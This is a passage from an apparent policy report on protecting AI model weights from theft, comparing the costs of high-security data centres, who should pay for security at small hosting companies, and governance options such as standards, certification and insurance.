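Protection against the most capable states takes years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the American government own them. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would disconnect the network from the outside world and require staff to move large amounts of data between the most protected sites on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

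A more limited facility is possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that only run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. The sites would have few outside connections, software that operators can't easily change and strict limits on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the sites would not replace the data centres that serve ordinary customers.

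Delay can cost as much as construction. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $1.4 million for each day of delay. The estimate isn't specific to security, but if extra security work delayed such a data centre by one day, the loss would exceed the price of the keys for all 5,000 employees.

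Developers still have reason to start early on protection against states. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some have to be included then. A developer designing a data centre now therefore has to decide early how secure it should be. The cost comparison shows only that the developer has no good financial reason to leave its ordinary logins unprotected in the meantime.

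### Who should pay at small hosts?

Small hosts can afford most of SL2 but not SL3. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. A host with 30 employees would need a security team almost as large as its current staff. RAND advises companies at the lower levels to rely on established security products, which spread the cost of specialists over many customers.

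The risk of weight theft alone would justify very little spending at such a company. In the earlier middle estimate, a typical small company has about a 0.24% chance a year of losing weights to criminals. If a theft cost it $1 million, the expected loss would be $2,400 a year. But hardware keys, patching and narrow permissions also protect against ransomware, which is much more likely. The host therefore has good reason to pay for these basics itself and include them in its prices.

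A licensed closed model is different because its developer has far more to lose than the host. The developer should pay for any protection beyond the basics, perhaps by accepting a lower licence fee, and withhold the weights until that protection is in place. The developer chose to make the extra copy and can better judge how dangerous a theft would be.

The case for public money depends on who would suffer from a theft. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm, and because spending more than their rivals may put them behind. This is a strong argument for helping to protect a model that could endanger the public, but a much weaker one for a customer's version of a model that anyone can download, since its owner would bear most of the loss.

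### Standards, audits and insurance

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It proposes four approaches for AI and rates the security each would achieve.

| Approach | Who would take part | Main checks | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
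| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and test attacks by the government | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the American government | Outside assessors and regular scans | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside auditors and regular scans | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies that choose to cooperate | None required | Low |

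All four target developers of advanced models, so they wouldn't automatically apply to a small host. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could keep small firms out of the market, and recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and resources. For hosts, certification may be more useful than its low rating suggests. If the leading developers supplied weights only to certified hosts, a host that wanted their business would have to get certified. The certification audit should test whether an ordinary employee's login can reach a customer's model, which a general security certificate may not show.

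Technical standards are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, examines threats and gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) looks for gaps in the standards for data centres that train frontier models. It emphasises threats from states and sophisticated insiders, but tighter limits on what insiders can open would also help against a criminal with a stolen login.

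Another proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest from the security company OPAQUE, would let weights run only on approved hardware (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). A common format could help a developer set the same conditions for every host. But OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so hosts can't yet rely on it.

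Insurance could give small companies a more immediate reason to improve their security. Insurers often ask about multifactor authentication before they sell cover, and a false or incomplete answer can be expensive. The Canadian city of Hamilton said in 2025 that its insurer had refused to pay for a ransomware attack, which cost the city about C$18 million, because it had not fully adopted multifactor authentication. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has proposed combining insurance with standards and audits for AI, so that companies with better controls pay less.

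Insurers would struggle to set a fair price for covering weight theft because there are few known cases. Cyber policies also commonly exclude the lost value of a company's trade secrets, which may include its weights. Insurers therefore have more reason to demand secure logins and backups, which reduce ransomware claims, than to ask how many people can copy a model.
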